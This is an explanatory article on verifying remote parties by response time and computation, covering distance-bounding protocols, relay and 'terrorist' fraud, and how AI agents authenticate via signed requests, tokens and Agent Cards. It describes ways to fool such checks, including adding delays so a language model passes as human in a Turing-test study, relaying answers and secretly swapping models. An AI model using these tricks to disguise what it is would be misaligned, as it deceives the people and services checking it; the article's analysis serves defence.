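# Using time and computation limits to verify AI agents, models and humans

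## What can a response time or a finished computation prove?

Timing-based and computation-based verification use how fast a remote party answers, or how much calculation it has completed, to learn something about it. A door lock can time a contactless card's replies to check that the card is nearby, and a website can make each visitor's computer do a little work before it serves a page. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions, such as sending web requests, over several steps. Some online services already exist only for agents. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a social network where agents post and vote and a marketplace where agents hire other agents, and says that none of the services it lists checks whether its users are agents.

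### A test between two agents

Suppose an AI agent that buys spare parts for a repair shop gets a message from a stranger offering a gearbox. The stranger says it is also an AI agent, acting for a dealer. The buyer's agent has no particular reason to believe this, so it writes a page of new text and a question whose answer depends on details scattered through the page. It sends both and continues the conversation if the right answer comes back within 15 seconds.

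The stranger is the prover, which makes a claim about itself and must support it. The buyer's agent is the verifier, which checks the claim by sending a challenge. The challenge must be fresh, meaning that the prover could not have predicted it. Otherwise the prover could look up a stored answer, and the response time would show only how fast it can search. Round-trip time is the time between the verifier sending the challenge and receiving the reply. The time threshold, written τ, is the longest response time the verifier accepts.

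Such a test is sound if parties that lack the claimed property fail, except with some small probability ε, and complete if parties that have the property pass, except with some small probability δ. The choice of τ trades soundness against completeness. The 15-second limit above comes from a prototype by Xu and colleagues, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. But 2 of 20 sessions contained a round that took longer than 15 seconds, so lateness alone makes δ about 0.1. A longer τ would let those sessions pass, along with anyone else who needs the extra time.

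### Who, what, which, where and how much

The stranger's short message made more than one claim, and each needs evidence of its own. A party on a network may claim something about

- who it is, for instance that it acts for a certain dealer. The usual support is a credential: a key, token or certificate which shows that some authority enrolled its holder;
- what kind of thing it is: a human, a script that follows fixed rules, or an AI agent;
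- which model it runs, which matters to a customer who pays for a large model and may be getting a cheaper one;
- where it is, which matters when a contract or an export rule ties a chip to one country;
- how much work it has done, as when a website asks for the answer to a costly puzzle.

A credential is evidence of who is responding, but people often take it as proof of what is responding. Xu and colleagues point out that an operator can enrol a human, a script and an agent and give all three identical tokens, so the verifier can't tell them apart. People also read too much into finished computations. Several hobbyist websites try to admit only AI agents by asking visitors to compute a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of some data, within a few seconds. A ten-line script can do that, so the answer shows that a computer did some work, but not whether anything with an agent's abilities was present.

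Xu and colleagues distinguish agents, scripts and humans by ability and speed. An agent can act, reason and remember from one round to the next, all within a time limit τ. A script lacks at least one of these abilities, while a human has all three but is too slow. Only speed separates humans from agents under this definition, so telling them apart depends on what response times can prove.

### Four limits

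A test based on response time or required computation works only if it relies on something the prover cannot do. Protocols use four such limits.

The speed of light is a physical limit. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometres per second. A reply that arrives ρ seconds after the challenge has made the trip both ways, so it came from a distance of at most

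d = ½ · ⅔ · c · ρ

where c is the speed of light. One millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 kilometres. (The two thirds is a fact about glass. Radio through air is faster, and a verifier who wants the guarantee of physics proper has to use c itself and accept a circle half as wide again.) A party further away than the limit can still get a reply in on time if it sends the reply early, but then the reply left before the challenge could reach its sender. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) states this as a lemma: such a reply cannot depend on the fresh challenge. The sender has to guess. Against a challenge of one bit a guess succeeds half the time, and against twenty in a row about once in a million.

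The precision of this limit depends on how predictable the prover's computing time is. *Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017), a survey of protocols that use round-trip time to put an upper limit on how far away the prover is, gives the example of a smart card that needs 100 milliseconds to compute a reply and varies by 0.1%. That variation is a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 kilometres. (The survey prints 30,000 kilometres, presumably a slip for metres.) If an AI agent takes seven seconds to read a page, give or take a few seconds, its reasoning time varies far too much to show where it is. The part of the exchange used as evidence of location therefore has to involve almost no computation.

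When a computation's steps must be done in sequence, there is a mathematical limit on how few steps can complete it. Suppose a computer hashes a number, then hashes the result, and repeats this a trillion times. Each step needs the output of the step before, so a thousand processors finish no sooner than one. As far as anyone knows there is no shortcut, though for most such functions that is a well-tested belief and not a theorem. How many seconds the steps take depends on the fastest chip anyone owns, so a verifier who wants to convert steps into time has to guess what hardware other people have.

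The total cost of computation is an economic limit. A verifier can impose it with a proof-of-work puzzle, which takes many tries to solve but only one to check. For example, finding an input whose hash begins with twenty zero bits takes about a million tries on average. Unlike the chain of hashes, this work can be divided among processors, and a thousand of them finish a thousand times sooner. The verifier can therefore learn little about the prover from the finishing time, except perhaps how much money it has. The answer is evidence that somebody made roughly a million tries. Whether that many tries deters anyone depends on the price of electricity and what the prover stands to gain.

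The last limit is biological, the speed at which people read and type. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put average silent reading in English at 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Typing is slower. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* found that most of the 168,000 people in its online study typed 30 to 60 words per minute, though some passed 120.

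Xu and colleagues turn figures of this kind into a minimum time for a person. They count text in tokens, the chunks in which language models process it, at about three quarters of an English word each. For a text of L tokens and an answer of A tokens, their formula in seconds is

T ≥ L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9

with terms for reading, for one decision and for typing. Their average text has 682 tokens and their longest answer about 10, which gives 148 seconds, some twenty times what the agent needed. They call this a strict lower bound, and it isn't one, because averages went into it. Someone who reads 300 words per minute and types 120 would need about 106 seconds by the same formula, and the formula supposes that the person reads every word. The gap is wide enough to survive the correction. Still, the human side of it is a model. No people took the test, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

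Researchers have also tried to state the human limit more generally, in bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an estimate by Zheng and Meister that a person's behaviour in total puts out about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. It also reports an objection that the figure seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Reading a page and answering a question is deliberate, so the estimate is much safer to use for a text challenge than for a test of reflexes or hand movements.

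### Why a slow answer proves so little

Three of these limits, when they enter a timed test, do so in the same way: as a floor under the response time. Write m for the shortest time in which a correct answer could arrive if some hypothesis about the prover were true, say that it is in Sydney, or that it is a person working without help. If the answer arrives sooner than m, the hypothesis is false. If it arrives later, the hypothesis survives, and so does every other hypothesis whose own floor lies below the time on the clock. (Proof-of-work puts its floor under effort instead, but the logic is similar. An answer shows that somebody did the work, whereas a missing answer may only mean that nobody bothered.)

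Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use network delay in this way to check where a rented graphics processor is. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, round-trip times ruled out nine of eleven candidate sites, from Sydney to New York, leaving Sofia and Reykjavik. Reykjavik remained only because the measured round trips were too slow to exclude it. In a later run on a different machine, with many more measuring points, some of them nearby, the same method excluded all eleven false sites.

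A prover can choose to respond more slowly. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz (2021) designed a system in which servers check one another's locations by sending probes, each containing a fresh random number that the reply must repeat. A dishonest server can delay its reply to seem further away than it is, but it cannot seem nearer because it must receive the number before replying. Radio is a partial exception, because delays can sometimes be detected there. *Message Time of Arrival Codes* (2019) cites work in which a receiver could, under certain conditions, detect that someone had increased the measured distance. This detection depends on how the signal encodes each bit, and offers little help with a chat message.

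The same asymmetry holds between people and machines. A person cannot read as fast as a language model, but a program can delay its replies. The idea is as old as the Turing test. In a sample dialogue in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the answer to an addition problem comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen delayed each message from their AI systems according to its length and the length of the message before it. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a certain character, interrogators who chatted for five minutes with it and a person picked it as the human 73% of the time. The experiment did not vary the delay, so it cannot show how much the delay contributed.

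So a maximum response time can keep unaided people out of a place meant for machines, but a minimum response time keeps out only machines whose operators haven't added a delay.

Even a reply that arrives within τ leaves some uncertainty, because the verifier has to set τ above the slowest honest reply. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking the location of chips over mobile networks, reports that honest round trips on an ordinary 5G connection range from about 27 to 57 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, that 30-millisecond spread corresponds to 3,000 kilometres.

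### Who solved it?

In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described how a novice could hold their own against two chess grandmasters if the novice played both by post and forwarded each grandmaster's moves to the other. The novice needs no skill at chess, and neither grandmaster could discover the trick by examining the moves, because the moves are excellent. Avoine and colleagues trace the study of relays back to this puzzle. In a relay, someone passes a challenge to another party and returns that party's answer as their own.

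A correct answer therefore shows that the challenge was solved, but not that the party who sent the answer solved it. Timing helps only by limiting how far the challenge could have travelled. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) notes that even protocols designed against relays detect only unexpected delay, which may indicate a relay. This works only if the detour takes a long time compared with the slack in τ. A round trip through fibre to the far side of the Earth takes about a fifth of a second, which is easy to detect for a door lock, where nanoseconds matter, but too short to notice under a 15-second threshold.

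A correct reply from the buyer's agent after seven seconds is good evidence that no unaided person read the page and typed the answer. A person using an agent could still have produced it, and Xu and colleagues list a human with suitable tools among the parties their test cannot exclude by construction. Their definition counts whatever shows the required abilities within τ as an agent, so a seller cannot learn from the test whether a person was giving the orders. A finished proof-of-work doesn't show who did the work either, because anyone can do the million tries and hand over the result.

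A verifier needs more than response time to tie an answer to a particular party. Alpay and Alpay use small, stable differences in memory timing that distinguish one chip from another, so a nearby stand-in would return the wrong pattern. Software has no physical differences to measure, so the prover usually signs its reply with a secret key instead. The signature shows that someone with access to the key approved the answer, but the answer may still have come from elsewhere.

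## How do AI agents identify themselves to one another today, and what is left unproved?

Nearly all identity schemes now in use for AI agents rely on secret keys. An agent or its operator uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. The schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the public key and what the agent signs. Response time plays almost no part in any of them.

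### A signed request, step by step

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy that line, and a cloud company may rent the same address to one customer after another. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, Meunier (2025) proposed that automated visitors sign their requests instead, a scheme developers call Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, set out the current version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. In September 2026 it became a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and its details may still change.

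Suppose a dealer really does back the stranger's offer of a gearbox to the repair shop. The dealer's agent wants to send a request to the shop's server.

1. The dealer creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in a file at a fixed address on its own website. Each key in the file can carry a start date and an end date. In Meunier and Major's sample file they are 30 days apart.
2. The agent writes an ordinary web request and adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel ahead of the content. One header gives the address of the dealer's website. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which the signature begins and ceases to be valid, and a fingerprint of the key. The last holds the signature itself. It must cover at least the name of the receiving site and the dealer's address, and Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within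 24 hours.
3. The shop's server reads the dealer's address, fetches the key file over an encrypted connection (unless it has a recent copy), picks the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature. It has to store each key together with the address that published it, or it could credit one operator with another's request.

The outcome is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". It is "unverified" when, for instance, the dealer's website is down and the server cannot get the key. Meunier and Major insist on separating this outcome from the other two because an outage is not evidence of dishonesty.

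A valid signature proves that a holder of a key published at the operator's URL signed the message. It does not prove who the operator is, that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. The protocol aims only to let a site recognise an honest visitor when it returns. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under another, and the protocol does not try to prevent this.

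A Web Bot Auth signature covers the body of a request only if the agent adds a digest of it. Someone who observes a signature with minimal coverage can reuse it at the same site until it expires. A server can also send a fresh random value as a challenge and ask for a signature that covers it, which shows that the signer had access to the key after the server sent the value. Web Bot Auth makes this challenge optional.

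Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature. They warn against drawing any conclusion from a missing signature, such as that the sender is a person or is hiding something.

### Tokens and certificates

Web Bot Auth is for parties with no previous arrangement. Where an arrangement exists, agents mostly use the credentials that companies already issue to other software. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0. An authorisation server, perhaps run by a parts marketplace, issues the agent an access token, a string of characters that entitles its holder to do certain things for a set time. The agent attaches the token to each request. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, also relies on OAuth, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of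 Standards and Technology (NIST) by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026).

Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for any person or service that obtains them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that such tokens therefore "do not prove identity". People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

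One remedy is to tie the token to a key. Under a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the agent signs a small statement for each request with a private key that the issuer has linked to the token, so a copied token is useless without the key. Mutual TLS checks for a key when the connection opens. TLS is the encryption used by https web addresses, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key.

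A Web Bot Auth signature is not tied to the connection. It travels inside the request and passes through intermediaries intact, so the final server can still check it, which Meunier and Major count as an advantage. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and his colleague Jonathan Hoyland feared the mechanism might be too weak for its purpose, and asked for comments on a way to bind the signature to the TLS channel. This binding would limit the reuse of signatures but would not stop a relay.

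There is little interest in inventing new credentials for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft with authors from Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, aims to apply OAuth and related standards to agents and identify the gaps. That is sensible engineering, but the designers of those standards wanted to control which software may do what and had no reason to ask whether the software could think, so the standards don't address that question.

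### Agent Cards

A credential lets the dealer's agent in but doesn't show the shop's agent what the dealer's agent can do. The shop's agent can learn this through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025 that lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over tasks. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* cites a Linux Foundation count of more than 150 organisations supporting it by April 2026, up from about 50 at the launch. Such support takes an organisation very little effort, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents use the protocol.

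Under A2A, each agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a short structured file at a fixed address on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists eight required fields: name, description, version, the addresses where the agent takes requests, capabilities, input formats, output formats and skills. The shop's agent might find a skill called "gearbox quotes" on the dealer's card. The card can also list the login methods the dealer's server accepts.

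Each side then checks the other. According to Google's 2025 version of the specification, the shop's agent should check the TLS certificate of the dealer's server, and it obtains its own credentials outside the protocol. The dealer's server must authenticate every request it receives, under a version 1.0 rule quoted in AI Era's *A2A Protocol*. Familiar methods include OAuth, mutual TLS and API keys (fixed passwords for software).

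None of this tests the claims on the card. Xu and colleagues point out that operators write the claims about their own agents, and neither the protocol nor the registry requires proof. A person, or the owner of a simple script, could claim advanced reasoning on a published card.

Version 1.0 does let operators sign their cards. The operator puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and signs it. The reader fetches the key that the signature names and uses it to check the signature against the card, as a walkthrough from the Agentic AI Foundation explains. The signature is optional, and it does not make the card's claims true. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, it establishes that the card is intact and who signed it, but not that the agent is safe or reliable.

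The card need not name a model either, since none of its eight required fields is for one. This fits the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which describes agents as potentially opaque. One of its goals is to let agents work together without access to each other's internals. A company has good reasons to want that, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know which model is handling the work.

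### Visa's register of shopping agents

Payment companies add a prior check of the agent's operator, which Web Bot Auth and Agent Cards lack. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, with Cloudflare as a partner (TechAfrica News, 2025). The commercial problem was that software that shops quickly looks like fraud. Agent purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems block, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*.

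VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes how Visa vets agents through a programme called Intelligent Commerce. Each approved agent receives its own signing key. When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request and states its intent, such as viewing a product's details or buying it. It can also send payment information and data the shop can use to recognise the customer. The signatures follow the Web Bot Auth pattern. According to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, the shop checks them against a directory of public keys that Visa runs.

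Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says the check ensures "the request, and thus the agent, is authentic". The signature shows the shop that the signed parts of the request are authentic, but it doesn't establish that the agent is. That conclusion depends on how well Visa examined the agent when it enrolled and how carefully the operator has guarded the key since then. Visa's approval is also weak evidence about the software the agent runs months later.

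Still, a shop that trusts Visa's vetting knows much more about an agent than a shop that has only a web address. The approach is also spreading, at least in published guidance. In its guide for merchants, Mastercard asks them to test whether their systems validate Web Bot Auth signatures and payment signatures.

### Agent, script or person?

A valid signature on the gearbox offer and a convincing card don't prove that an agent made the offer, because a salesman or a script could also have used the dealer's key.

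Web Bot Auth signatures were not designed to prove that a visitor is an AI agent. Meunier and Major define an agent as an "orchestrated user agent" and give as examples Chromium, a web browser, and cURL, a small program that fetches web pages on command. The user behind it may be a human or another system. Google's reCAPTCHA service has a similar limitation, according to Xu and colleagues. It labels traffic as "agentic" based on signals that the visitor supplies, such as these signatures, and then scores the visitor's apparent intent.

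An agent can also be mistaken for a human. When a customer gives an agent their password, the agent looks like the customer, and *Back to the Future* acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell the two apart. Personhood credentials certify that the holder enrolled as a human, but they can't distinguish the holder from an agent the holder allows to use them.

Establishing which model an agent runs is harder still. Web Bot Auth allows additional signed headers, so an agent could name its model in one, but the signature would show only that the key holder made the claim. An operator who had secretly switched to a cheaper model could sign the same header with the same key, and it would pass every check. Better evidence would have to come from the machine itself, for instance through hardware attestation, or from the model's behavior.

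NIST's project does not yet cover external agents from untrusted sources, such as the gearbox seller's. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agent identities from human ones, but their first effort is limited to accounts inside an organisation that controls its agents and the systems they use. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November 2026.

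### Does it matter, if someone is responsible?

A good reply to this is that if the dealer's key signed the offer and the gearbox never arrives, the shop knows whom to pursue, whether a salesman, a script or a language model wrote the message. Businesses have long traded on this basis, accepting orders on headed paper without asking whether the director typed them.

Xu and colleagues want tests of what the other party is, but they accept that credentials are effective at establishing accountability. Others put accountability first. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry coalitions say organisations must be able to reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility when an agent fails. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a commentator, Surace, who wants every agent to have a human owner who signs off on what it may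 do.

For ordinary purchases this reply is largely right. It needs three things, though, and the schemes above don't always supply them.

An agent's key must be traceable to a person or organisation, but a Web Bot Auth signature only traces it to a web address. That address may belong to an established firm or to someone who registered it the night before. Vetting like Visa's can close this gap, but only for those who enrol.

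Identification also depends on the right person having held the key. If a thief uses it, the records attribute the thief's actions to the owner. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The owner can remove the stolen key from the published file, but each server keeps accepting it until its stored copy of the file expires, and Meunier and Major's sample file allows servers to keep a copy for a day.

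Finally, accountability works only if the injured party notices the injury. A missing gearbox is hard to overlook, but a customer who pays for a large model and gets a small one may never find out, and a network meant only for agents can't expel a human member it hasn't detected. Accountability helps little in these cases without a way to check what the holder is, which was the original problem.

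### When an agent acts for someone else

The coalitions in Kotz's summary also ask for a clear distinction between what a human intended and what an agent did. A shared password loses that distinction, because the log lists every action under the shop owner's name. Since 2020, an OAuth standard called Token Exchange (RFC 8693) has offered a better method, using tokens that can name both the person and the agent.

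Suppose the owner lets a buying agent order parts, and the buying agent hands the delivery to a shipping agent. The token that the shipping agent presents to a haulage firm could contain these lines:

```
"sub": "owner@repairshop.example",
"aud": "https://haulage.example",
"scope": "book-delivery",
"act": {
  "sub": "shipping-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "buying-agent" }
}
```

The first line names the subject, the person on whose authority the agents act. The next two give the service at which the token is valid and what it permits. The "act" field names the current actor, with the previous actor nested inside. When the buying agent passed the task on, the authorisation server exchanged its token for this one. The server could narrow the permission at that point, so the shipping agent can book a delivery but can't order a second gearbox. Under the standard, the haulage firm should base its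 decision on the owner and the shipping agent alone. The inner part of the chain, which names the buying agent, serves only as an audit trail.

How to handle authorisation across longer chains of people and agents is not yet settled. *Back to the Future* mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in progress that would carry the context of an authorisation along such a chain and reduce the authority at each handover. Booth and colleagues ask for advice on "on behalf of" arrangements, among other questions.

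Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, and an example in the draft shows why signatures alone can't prove it. Alice's agent fetches a page using a remote browser, which runs on another company's computer. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The website can verify both signatures, which shows that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but Meunier and Major note that this does not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

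Even a complete token shows only that the owner's account granted a permission, perhaps with a click, which is weaker evidence of the owner's wishes than it seems. *Back to the Future* warns of consent fatigue, in which people whose agents ask for approval too often learn to press "allow" without reading. The log then records their approval even though they never considered the request.

A token can record only the handovers that go through its issuer. If the buying agent describes the job to another agent in an ordinary message and sends on the answer under its own name, the issuer creates no new token, and the haulage firm would see only the buying agent.

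## How does distance bounding stop a relayed answer?

A buying agent that sends on another agent's answer under its own name is doing what the novice did in Conway's chess puzzle. Encryption and signatures don't help, because everything that reaches the verifier really did come from the genuine prover. Avoine and colleagues therefore argue that the verifier has to bring in the physical setting of the exchange. Of the physical measurements researchers have tried, travel time has held up best, and distance-bounding protocols rely on it. (Signal strength fails as soon as an attacker transmits more loudly.)

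### Cards, car keys and three frauds

A contactless card answers any reader that powers it up, whether or not its owner knows. Two linked devices, one near the card and one at the payment terminal or locked door, can relay the messages over a distance beyond the card's own radio range. Avoine and colleagues list demonstrations of this attack against contactless cards, British chip-and-PIN payments and cars with keyless entry. The timing rules of the day did not prevent it. *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, points out that a card that follows the common contactless standard, ISO 14443, can make the reader wait up to 4.949 seconds, which is long enough for a radio signal to travel to the Moon and back.

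Researchers classify cheating by who is dishonest. In distance fraud, a prover acting alone pretends to be nearer than it is. For example, someone under house arrest could go out while making their ankle bracelet appear to be at home.

In mafia fraud, the prover is honest and far away, and an attacker sits between it and the verifier. Relay attacks on cards and car keys are examples. The name goes back to the cryptographer Adi Shamir's claim that his identification protocol would stay secure even after a million runs in a Mafia-owned shop. In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio described a relay attack to show that this was too optimistic.

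In terrorist fraud, the distant prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass once, without giving the accomplice any advantage in later attempts. Stajano, Wong and Christianson illustrate it with a terrorist who wants to enter a country and a sympathetic citizen who supplies the right answers to the immigration officer's questions. Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade's *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats* gives a milder example, in which someone wants to let a friend open their locker today but not next week.

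### Turning time into distance

Radio travels at very nearly c. If a reply arrives t seconds after the challenge left, the prover's distance d satisfies

d ≤ c(t − t_processing)/2

where t_processing is the time the prover's device spends producing the reply. Each nanosecond of delay that the verifier can't account for adds 15 centimetres.

The subtraction is the weak point, because a cheat can use a faster device. If an honest card needs 100 nanoseconds to reply and the verifier subtracts 100, a device that needs only 20 will seem 12 metres nearer than it is. A careful verifier therefore subtracts only the shortest time that any device could need. Better still, the protocol can require so little processing that there is hardly anything to subtract.

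Ordinary cryptography is too slow to include in the timed part of the protocol. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) considers a cheap card that takes several milliseconds to do a cryptographic calculation, in an application that can tolerate a timing variation of only tens of nanoseconds. Protocol designers therefore put the cryptography before or after the timed part and time only the exchange of single bits.

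Single bits also help because a cheat who receives a long challenge can start working on the answer before the end of the message has arrived. A slow signal also lets an attacker gain time. If the verifier times ultrasound, for instance, an attacker can carry the message by radio so that it arrives early.

The radio channel's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it occupies, also limits how precisely distance can be measured. The smallest distance a channel can resolve is roughly the speed of light divided by its bandwidth. Hancke and Kuhn calculated that the data channel of an ordinary contactless card, at about 300 kilohertz, resolves distances only to about a kilometre, which is too coarse to show that a card is at a shop counter. They proposed ultra-wideband radio, which sends very short pulses across a wide range of frequencies.

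### Brands and Chaum: commit, answer, sign

Brands and Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocol in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994). The version that resists both distance fraud and mafia fraud has three stages.

1. In the slow setup, the prover picks n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the prover can no longer change the bits, and the verifier can't yet read them.
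2. In the fast stage, the verifier sends one random bit cᵢ and starts a clock. The prover immediately returns rᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. They repeat this n times with a new challenge each time.
3. In the final check, the prover opens the commitment and signs the list of all challenges and replies. The verifier accepts if every reply was correct and on time and the signed challenges are the ones it sent.

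If an attacker is at the door while the real card is kilometres away, the attacker has no time to forward a challenge and wait for the card's reply. The attacker can only guess, and each guess has a 50% chance of being right.

The attacker could instead question the card before the timed stage begins, using invented challenges. The replies would reveal every mᵢ, and the attacker could then answer all the verifier's challenges correctly and on time. But the card signs the challenges it received. Unless the attacker invented exactly the sequence that the verifier later chose, the signature won't match. Either way the attacker needs n lucky guesses in a row, which has probability

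(1/2)ⁿ

For n = 32 that is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

The commitment protects against distance fraud. Without it, a distant prover could send random replies early and then choose values of mᵢ that made them correct. Once the prover has committed to the bits, an early reply is correct only if the prover guessed the challenge, so the probability that all n early replies are correct is again (1/2)ⁿ.

### Hancke and Kuhn: two registers

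Computing a signature is demanding for a card that draws all its power from the reader. Hancke and Kuhn designed a protocol that needs neither a signature nor a commitment.

The card and the reader share a secret key K. In the slow setup, the reader sends a nonce, a value that it will never use again. Both sides feed K and the nonce into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They split the resulting 2n bits into two rows, called registers, of n bits each. In round i of the fast stage, the reader's challenge tells the card which register to read, and the card returns the i-th bit of that register and discards the other one. Hancke and Kuhn illustrate this with eight rounds:

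| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Register 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The card only has to look up one of two stored bits, which takes a few logic gates and no clock. The reader has calculated the same registers, so it can check each reply and its timing directly, without any further messages.

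Leaving out the signature has a price. An attacker can again question the card early with invented challenges, and now no signed list will expose the invention. In half the rounds the invented challenge matches the real one, and the attacker knows the answer. In the other half the card has revealed the wrong bit and thrown away the right one, so the attacker guesses and is right half the time. The chance of a correct reply in one round is

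1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4

and over n rounds it is (3/4)ⁿ. For n = 32 that is about 1 in 10,000. Hancke and Kuhn say that their protocol needs about twice as many rounds as Brands and Chaum's for the same security. The ratio is in fact nearer 2.4, so matching 1 in 4.3 billion takes 78 rounds.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can't question the card twice in one run, once with each set of challenges. To prevent this, Hancke and Kuhn suggest that the card either block attempts to run it at double speed or contribute its own nonce, which would give a second run new registers.

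A dishonest card far from the reader also succeeds with probability (3/4)ⁿ. It knows both registers, so in the rounds where they hold the same bit, about half of them, it can safely reply before the challenge arrives. In the other rounds it has to guess. This figure depends on the pseudorandom function. Boureanu and Vaudenay, in *Optimal Proximity Proofs*, cite work constructing functions that satisfied the designers' stated assumptions but left the protocol trivially insecure.

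If noise corrupts one reply in twenty, a reader that requires 32 correct replies will reject an honest card about four times in five. If the reader allows up to two errors, it still rejects about one honest card in five, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 150. The solution is to use more rounds, which add little time when each lasts well under a microsecond. Noise also makes the missing signature an advantage. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the two sides would have to agree over a slower channel on which bits had arrived before the reader could check the signature.

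### Why a language model's answer can't carry the bound

If a language model replaces the card and is allowed one second to compute its reply, the verifier can't tell how much of that second the computation needed. A faster chip or a smaller model might have needed almost none of it, so the safe value of t_processing is zero. The bound is half the distance that light travels in a second, or 150,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, so the model could be running anywhere on Earth. The 15-second limit in Xu and colleagues' prototype gives a bound of 2.25 million kilometres.

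Knowing more about the model helps only a little. Even if the verifier knew that no hardware could produce the answer in under 0.9 seconds, the remaining tenth of a second would still allow the model to be up to 15,000 kilometres away. To place the model within 150 metres, the verifier would have to know the minimum computing time to within a microsecond, and the next generation of chips would make that figure wrong.

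Hancke and Kuhn's card can prepare its answers in advance because each round has only two possible questions. A model asked about a page of fresh text can't prepare this way, because the question could be almost anything. The verifier could cut its questions down to one bit each, but then a small circuit would reply by looking up stored bits, and the model would have no part in the timed exchange.

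A useful distance bound therefore requires a fast reply from hardware that holds a secret key, and the bound applies to that hardware. A chip next to the model's processor could answer one-bit challenges within nanoseconds, which would show that the chip was in the building. The verifier would need separate evidence that the model ran on the same machine. Proposals for verifying the location of AI chips also time a keyed reply from the hardware, but usually over ordinary networks, where delays are much less predictable.

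### When the real prover wants to help

Both protocols fail against terrorist fraud, because a distant prover can give an accomplice what is needed for one run without revealing the long-term key. Avoine and colleagues put the attack's probability of success at 1 in each case.

Timing can't stop an accomplice who is near the verifier and got help before the clock started. Boureanu and Vaudenay state the underlying guarantee as a lemma: once a party near the verifier sees a fresh challenge, it cannot get help from far away in time to answer. The lemma doesn't cover help given beforehand.

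No protocol can stop a prover from giving away the key or lending the card. Designers therefore aim only to ensure that a prover can't usefully help someone else without revealing the key. They usually do this by tying the replies to the long-term secret. In a protocol that Bussard and Bagga published in 2005, the second register is the prover's secret key encrypted with the first. Either register alone reveals nothing, but anyone who has both can work out the key. The locker's owner can no longer let the friend in just once, because the friend would learn the key and could come back at any time.

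This deters only a prover who values the key, such as the owner of a locker. A person under house arrest may gladly give an accomplice the key to the bracelet, since it protects nothing the wearer wants to keep secure.

The defence can also weaken protection against mafia fraud. *Subtle kinks in distance-bounding* (2013) examined several well-known protocols and found that when the replies depend on the long-term key, an attacker who interferes with them may be able to learn that key gradually. An honest owner who would never help a thief is then less secure than without the defence. However, the paper also found that tying the replies to the key sometimes improves resistance to distance fraud.

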